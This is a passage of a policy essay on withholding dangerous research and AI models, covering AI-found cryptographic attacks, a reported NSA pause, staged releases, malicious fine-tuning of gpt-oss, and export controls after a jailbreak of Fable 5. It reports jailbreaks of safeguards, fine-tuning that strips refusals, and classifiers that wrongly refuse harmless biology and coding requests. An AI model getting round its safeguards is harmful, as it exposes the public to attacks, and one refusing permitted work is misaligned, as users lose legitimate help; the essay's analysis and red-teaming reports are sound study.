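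On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and paused it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. Scientists and institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. The NIH told grantees to identify affected projects by the end of June, then suspended dozens of them. The deadline for the new policy passed in September 2025 without a replacement, leaving the pause with no clear end date.

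Reviewing an experiment in advance prevents leaks better than editing a paper, because no dangerous result exists yet. The equivalent for AI would be a review before training. But a biologist who plans to make a virus more transmissible can say so in the proposal, while a developer usually learns what a model can do only by testing it. The pathogen rules are also enforced mostly through grants. The 2025 order called for a separate strategy on research without federal money, which shows how little the existing rules could do about it. Rules tied to grants would also miss most leading AI models.

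### The attack on HAWK

The old question of whether to limit the publication of cryptography research returned when AI models learned to find flaws in codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and $100,000 to find and check a better attack, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography.

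The attack uses a previously unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. For the smallest version of HAWK, it reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but their keys would have to double in size to regain the intended security, which removed much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

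Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry, and then published the full method with working code. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Publication was easy to justify because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything yet, and the competition exists to find such flaws. Outsiders could also check the attack quickly. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

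A second result was harder to check. The model spent a week finding a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. If a government or company kept such a finding within a small group, fewer people could notice a mistake. Anthropic ended its account by asking what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in a system people were using, a question it had to answer within months.

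### The reported pause in code-breaking research

On 2 December 2026, the NSA advised the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on mathematics that quantum computers are not expected to break. According to the advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and were withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery.

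Accounts of what the NSA asked for in return differ. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported that the agency had asked the two companies to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with it. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause but that it was unclear whether all of them did. He wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

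*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic paused in October. The sources also described draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

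On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *NSA backs AI firms in cryptography research row*, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The NSA disputed how its policy had been described but did not deny making the request. Several news organisations had reported the request independently, so it probably happened in some form, but there is much less evidence for the draft rules.

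OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that it was right for officials to decide who sees such findings and when. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. The companies' joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for a similar view. Geo News reported fears among non-American cryptographers that the government would classify their work and forbid them to see it. Davida's 1981 warning that voluntary review could lead to compulsory control also applies here, because companies that have already paused on request will find it harder to object if pausing becomes mandatory.

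The NSA issued a public warning, which VandeHei says came sooner than the companies had expected. An agency interested only in breaking foreign codes might have kept quiet. But a right to a first look would also let the NSA use a flaw against foreign targets before anyone fixed it. An appeal committee with a majority from outside the agency, as in the 1981 scheme, would be a sensible safeguard, provided its members had the clearances the study group lacked.

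### Why restraint is harder with weights

The voluntary review of the 1980s worked, as far as it did, partly because there were few researchers, and Wallerstein doubted that it would transfer to larger fields. AI seems better suited to it than one might expect, because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and officials could apparently reach three of them without passing a law. But voluntary review works only with developers who are willing to listen, and some of the leading open-weight developers are in China. Once a model's weights are public, many more people can use it to attack a cipher.

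Restriction is also easier when the hazard is confined to one part of the work. An editor can cut the methods from a paper on bird flu and leave the conclusions, and a company can announce a weakness while keeping the attack secret. Even then, the announcement is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, since rivals learn that there is something to find. Model weights have no separate hazardous section to remove. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from developing new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards are the closest equivalent to redaction, but only for hosted models.

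Reviewers had an easier task in the earlier cases too. The NSA understood cryptography as well as anyone, and its staff had only a 20-page paper to judge. Even so, the biosecurity board had the full text of Fouchier's paper and still split over it. Reviewers of an AI model have to rely on tests, and they also need competing developers to trust them.

Time limits have been the weakest part of these arrangements. Adleman's grant allowed 60 days for a review, and Anthropic gave HAWK's designers a month or two before publishing. Both periods had a definite purpose. But the flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, the 2025 pause on pathogen research outlasted its deadline, and nobody has announced an end date for the reported pause in code-breaking.

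Independent rediscovery also limits how long withholding research can help. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that other well-equipped laboratories can find them too. One of Reuters's sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic had its findings by October, when it reportedly paused, a competitor 90 days behind could have them in January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier, and many other organisations will presumably take longer. The 90-day estimate concerns models in general and may be wrong for cryptography. But if it is roughly right, secrecy will end before the repairs are complete, and a pause that also slows the defenders' research could leave them worse off.

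## Developers' own decisions to withhold or stage a release

AI companies were withholding models for safety reasons years before the NSA reportedly asked any of them to pause research. They know their models better than any official, but they also choose the tests, interpret the results and may profit from the outcome.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would publish only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam. OpenAI called this limited release an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model,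 but hoped to give the field time to discuss how to publish such models.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The first version had 124 million weights. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Before each step, OpenAI considered how easily a model of that size produced coherent text, how soon others would replicate it and whether anyone was misusing the earlier versions. Outside partners studied the larger versions before the public got them.

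When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported its findings and those of its partners. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small increase over the 774-million version made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

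The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the danger was small. By the end, the delay can't explain much of it, because Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues had already replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model at Brown University and published their weights (*OpenGPT-2*). OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since August. The company kept to its schedule partly to give future developers an example of a complete staged release. Such an example may have been useful, but it is a weak reason for withholding a model that people could already get elsewhere.

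Critics had attacked the decision from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that many academics thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media hype. The EFF, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had only listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, and that academics could not study those risks without the model. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but doubted that it needed so much fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

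In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang accepted secrecy for destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but not for most deceptive ones, which lose their power once the public knows about them. People who know about Photoshop, for example, no longer trust every photograph. If OpenAI thought GPT-2 was an exception, he wrote, it should commit to a release date. His argument is fairly persuasive for fake news but does not apply to hacking, since a hospital's software has the same flaws whether or not the staff know that a model can find them.

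### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Concern about hacking led to the most important case of a developer restricting its own model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

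One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic announced these flaws only after the software's maintainers had fixed them.

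Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only through hosted access, to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in free software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to free-software security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

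Before any wider release, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less capable model. It also promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reported that the project's partners, by then about 50, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

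Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 free-software projects itself. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as severe as the model had estimated. If the rest were similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and serious.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The company noted that most of the usual 90-day repair period remained and that it had probably missed some fixes. But about five months after the launch, VulnCheck (2026), a security vendor, counted 2,736 findings of all severities in Anthropic's public ledger, and maintainers had still fixed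 only 202 of them. The proportionality test favours a hold if defenders use the time, but here a shortage of people to check and repair software limited what they could do.

### The release of Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a similarly capable model to the public as Claude Fable 5. It gave the Glasswing partners the same underlying model, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore relied on controlling what most users could do with the model rather than waiting for the software to be repaired.

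Fable 5 works alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that examine requests. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and admitted that they would block some harmless requests. It said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

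In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic aimed to make any remaining attacks slow and expensive enough that it could notice and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model. Eighteen days later it decided that its own safeguards were strong enough. It had been working on them for months and may well have been right, but it had never published a level of resistance that they had to reach. Access has widened since then, except when the government suspended both models in June. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply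 for the tier that suits their work.

### Testing gpt-oss by making it dangerous

A developer that intends to publish the weights has to assume somebody will remove such safeguards. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning and assumes an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

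They first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and its general abilities did not suffer. They then trained it for biology, using web searches, expert questions and laboratory instructions in which it had to find errors planted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

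Overall, the altered model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On four external biology tests, the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web search. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

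This is a better test than counting how often the original model refuses, because it measures what an attacker could obtain. It is also a direct attempt to estimate marginal risk. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. On the other hand, most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for real weapons work, and an attacker might find a better training method.

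Marginal risk can also mislead when developers repeat the comparison for each release. Suppose each of five new models scores four points higher on a dangerous skill than the best open model before it. Each developer can fairly call its own increase small, but together they have raised the score by 20 points. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also review the cumulative trend.

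### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned a dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot did this in part with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 before publishing the weights on 4 November. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

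The removal doubled the model's failure rate, lowering its score from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33%. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement and published a model far better at this test than its predecessor. The removal was still a real change of policy. The Decoder reported that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

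Tse and colleagues consider data filtering one of the most durable defences for open weights, because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. In recent studies, models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training. However, users can supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

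Partial filtering may achieve little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear reduction in the model's biological ability compared with a similar model trained without this cut. Moonshot's filtering may also have come too late to be fully effective. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with much more training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. A test like OpenAI's would show how easily an attacker could restore the missing 9.5 points through further training.

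### Release rules with tiers

Tse and colleagues combine these methods in a rule for deciding whether to publish weights. The developer first tests the worst versions of the model that others could make through malicious fine-tuning and direct changes to the weights. It then compares these versions with existing open and closed models. The rule places the model in one of three zones based on the results and on how well society could withstand misuse.

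| Zone | Judgement | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even after malicious changes | Open weights, with documentation and continued attention to reported problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Staged release, access for approved researchers, gated download or hosted access |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line", for example in hacking or biology | None until a new evaluation |

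The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open weights than for hosted models, because hosts can block some misuse. Suppose a developer allows hosted models to score up to 75% on a hacking test, but open ones only up to 60%. Its new model scores 50% as built and 70% after malicious fine-tuning. The developer could offer the model as a hosted service, but the weights would fall in the yellow zone. The case for restricting access would be much stronger if the best existing open model scored 40% after the same fine-tuning than if it scored 68%. At 68%, withholding the weights for long would prevent little misuse, and a short staged release might be enough.

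These numbers are invented, and the framework contains none like them. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" because the same model may be more dangerous in a society with badly maintained software. That is reasonable, but it leaves developers so much freedom that two companies could follow the framework honestly and place the same model in different zones. The developer should at least publish its thresholds before it sees the results, so that it can't adjust them to fit a planned launch.

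The yellow zone also depends on keeping the weights secure. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI offered as a hosted service in 2022 before its planned release of the weights. Someone leaked them after 12 days.

### Commercial motives and chosen partners

Withholding a model can make it seem more powerful and keep customers paying for access. OpenAI's later decisions gave some support to critics of its decision to withhold GPT-2. Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI sold access to the next model, GPT-3, and gave only Microsoft access to the underlying network. But OpenAI published GPT-2's weights within nine months, which a company protecting a product would be unlikely to do.

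The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". Anthropic could answer that it gave away usage credits and postponed selling its best model to the public. But the postponement may have reduced its revenue less than it seems. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks until it had enough computing capacity, and it might also have lacked the capacity to serve Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

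Some of Fable 5's restrictions also protect Anthropic from competitors. Anthropic says it blocks distillation because a rival could copy the model's abilities and release them without safeguards. That risk is real, but the block would also stop a careful rival. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 also gives worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic should have to justify each restriction separately, because the danger of hacking cannot justify a limit on AI research.

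Restricted access also favours the companies that receive it. Microsoft and Google could search their products for flaws with a tool that smaller competitors lacked, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks gained early experience with a model that would change their business. Anthropic replies that billions of people depend on the partners' software, so repairing it first protects the most users. That justifies including Microsoft, but it doesn't justify letting Anthropic choose the partners, because Anthropic also sells to them.

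*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Such a board could include a wider range of users, and testers would not have to fear losing access if they published embarrassing results. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing. Its October access tiers let security professionals apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

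### Checking developers' claims

Schneier's main complaint was that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Results from Mozilla and the UK AI Security Institute are good evidence against that denial, although Anthropic acknowledged that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

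Anthropic had a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, and it found a way to make its claims about them partly verifiable. For many of the flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full description. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written the description by April. This can prove that Anthropic knew about a flaw, but not that releasing the model would have been dangerous or that the safeguards were good enough in June.

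Developers of open-weight models do not always publish such evidence either. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Moonshot was more open about its hacking tests, but Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures before it released the weights. Outsiders can now test the published model, but they still cannot verify how much the filtering reduced its abilities, because Moonshot has apparently not released the version that scored 90.5%.

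## Export controls on AI models

The US government overruled Anthropic three days after the company decided its safeguards were strong enough to release Fable 5. Congress had never passed a law on recalling AI models, so the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to regulate goods and technical knowledge that leave the country.

### How the export regulations work

The Export Administration Regulations mainly govern items with both civilian and military uses, while the State Department controls most weapons under separate rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Part 734* applies them to nearly everything inside the United States and to American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world. It also covers some foreign products, such as those in which controlled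 American parts make up more than a set share of the value, usually 25%.

Most items within this scope can leave the country without a licence. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, its destination, the buyer and the intended use. For example, a manufacturer may be free to ship a machine tool to Canada but need a licence to ship the same tool to China. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items and gives each type a code. Unlisted items seldom need a licence unless BIS has singled out the buyer or the use.

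If an employer in California shows controlled technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and read) to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the regulations treat this as a deemed export to India, and the employer may need a licence. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. It applies only if there is a "release", which means that the foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it in speech or writing.

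BIS normally changes its controls by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. It can also notify a single company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter takes effect at once and without public comment. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The most important exclusion for open weights is in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, which exempts unclassified technology and software from the regulations if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exclusion also covers talks at open conferences and manuscripts submitted to a journal for publication. Ron Fouchier, who needed a Dutch export licence to submit his bird flu paper, would probably not have needed one under these American rules. BIS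 has made two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a gun. Both stay controlled after publication.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS put model weights on its control list for the first time. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the new category covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply a model's weights by the tokens in its training text, and then by six. Meta had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

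6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

Llama 3.1's training compute was a little over a third of the threshold, but the rule would not have covered it in any case. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that BIS did not control weights that are freely available to the public. BIS reasoned that the benefits of publishing such weights outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since there would be no reason to steal a model when a better one could be downloaded for free. This was a crude test of marginal risk, and each stronger open model would have exempted more closed ones.

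Because published weights were exempt, a company could need a licence to send the weights of a very large model to its own data centre abroad, but not to release the same weights to the whole world. This difference is hard to defend on safety grounds, although it mattered less while the leading open models were well below the threshold. BIS was much stricter about closed weights and claimed authority even over those that foreign companies produced abroad in data centres with controlled chips.

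Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". No developer had to apply for a licence under it. But the section on foreign-made weights was still in the regulations on BIS's website in August 2026, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the withdrawal as a policy of non-enforcement.

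### The directive of 12 June 2026

The June dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner showed officials the jailbreak, and they asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the company refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety, so the government turned to export controls as a last resort. He also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

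On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company, "until further notice", to obtain an individual licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, he cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. He did not set out the evidence for this risk.

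The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Americans lost access even though export law does not restrict what one American supplies to another inside the country.

Anthropic replied the same evening that it had received only verbal evidence. As it understood the jailbreak, a user asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor, known ones. The company considered this a poor reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would practically stop new releases. But it did not deny that the state should be able to block unsafe models, provided a statute set out a fair and transparent process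 based on technical facts.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If so, the jailbreak as reported added almost nothing to what criminals could already do, and an order against it would fail the second step of the proportionality test. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its comparison covers only what the researchers obtained. A more persistent attacker might have got further with the same method, though the government has published no evidence that the method went further. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's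 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day.

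By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The company admitted that the classifier would also interrupt harmless programming work more often. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and had become more restricted in coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

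Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

1. It would give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
2. It would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
3. It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
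4. It would work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary industry standard for security and testing.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have used the same criteria in their dispute. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first two criteria.

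### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, from the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Both require an export, re-export or transfer. A customer in Paris who uses Fable 5 receives its answers but not its weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that users across the border gain access to the model's abilities without possessing the technology.

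The government's best argument is that Fable 5's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The law defines technology to include information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and Rozenshtein notes that the controlled items include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 writes part of an attack program for someone in Russia, the answer may qualify, and Anthropic has plainly sent it abroad. Nobody can list the dangerous answers in advance, so if the safeguards do not reliably block them, the government can argue that it has to stop foreign access altogether.

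The risk of distillation gives the government a second argument, because a foreign laboratory could imitate the model without seeing the weights. Officials could also cite BIS's rule that a software key for a controlled program needs the same licence as the program. An account on a hosted model has a similar function, although a software key usually unlocks a copy the user already has.

The case against the government starts from the meaning of "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic does not reveal the model's weights, source code or design to users. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if the user received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions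 for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. Its supporters apparently thought that BIS lacked this power. That is useful but inconclusive evidence that BIS does lack it, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power.

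The distillation argument has a weakness too. Under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner inside the country is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. Harvard Law Review argues by analogy that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make an ordinary chat a release of the model.

The argument about answers is harder to dismiss, but it does not fit the letter. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name and did not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items they would help to build. Most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with such items. The military intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas the order applied equally to civilians in other countries, such as Canada.

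The directive as written probably went beyond what the regulations allow when applied to ordinary customers. An order limited to users in the listed countries, or to help with writing attack programs, would have been easier to defend. The government's case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights, since weights are the clearest example of technology in an AI model. But barring those employees could have removed some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

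Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have used the exclusion for published technology, because so many people already had access to Fable 5. This defence looks weak. The public could buy Fable 5's answers, but Anthropic had never published the model's weights. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that users never receive the model.

### Weights before and after publication

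Whether the law reaches a model and whether an order against it would work are separate matters.

| Situation | Do the regulations cover it? | Would an order work? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends unpublished weights abroad | Probably, as an export of technology | Yes, if the developer obeys and nobody steals the weights |
| A foreign employee in the US handles unpublished weights | Probably, as a deemed export | Yes, but the developer loses the employee's work |
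| A foreign customer uses a hosted model | Disputed | Yes, because the host can switch it off |
| A developer publishes weights for the first time | Unclear | Only if it comes before publication |
| Someone abroad downloads weights already published | No | No |

One letter to Anthropic was enough to shut down two models worldwide, although its legal basis was doubtful. Once a model's weights are published, officials have no legal basis for such an order, and no one could carry it out. Export control therefore mainly restricts developers who can still monitor and correct their models, and hardly affects those who gave up that ability by publishing the weights. A developer worried about another letter could see this as a reason to publish.

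Whether BIS could stop a first publication depends on how one reads the exclusion for technology that "has been made available to the public". The weights are unpublished until the developer posts them, so BIS could try to require a licence for sending them abroad, including through a public website. The developer would answer that the act of posting the weights takes them outside the regulations, so publication can never need a licence.

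The text of the regulations better supports the developer. For certain encryption programs, BIS wrote a specific rule that putting them on a website accessible from abroad counts as an export unless the publisher takes precautions against unauthorised transfers. BIS would hardly have needed that rule if every posting were already an export. It has no such rule for model weights, and in 2025 it expressly left published weights uncontrolled. An "is informed" letter would not change this, because it can cover only items that are already subject to the regulations.

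BIS could change this by adding a third exception to the exclusion, alongside those for encryption and gun files. For example, the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability could remain controlled even when someone posts them online. A developer would then need a licence before publishing them, at least if it could not keep foreigners from downloading the files. The gun-file exception is a useful precedent because those files, like weights, are dangerous because of what a machine can do with them. But it is much narrower than an exception for weights would be, since a gun file has one purpose and a general AI model has thousands. An exception for weights would also face free-speech challenges.

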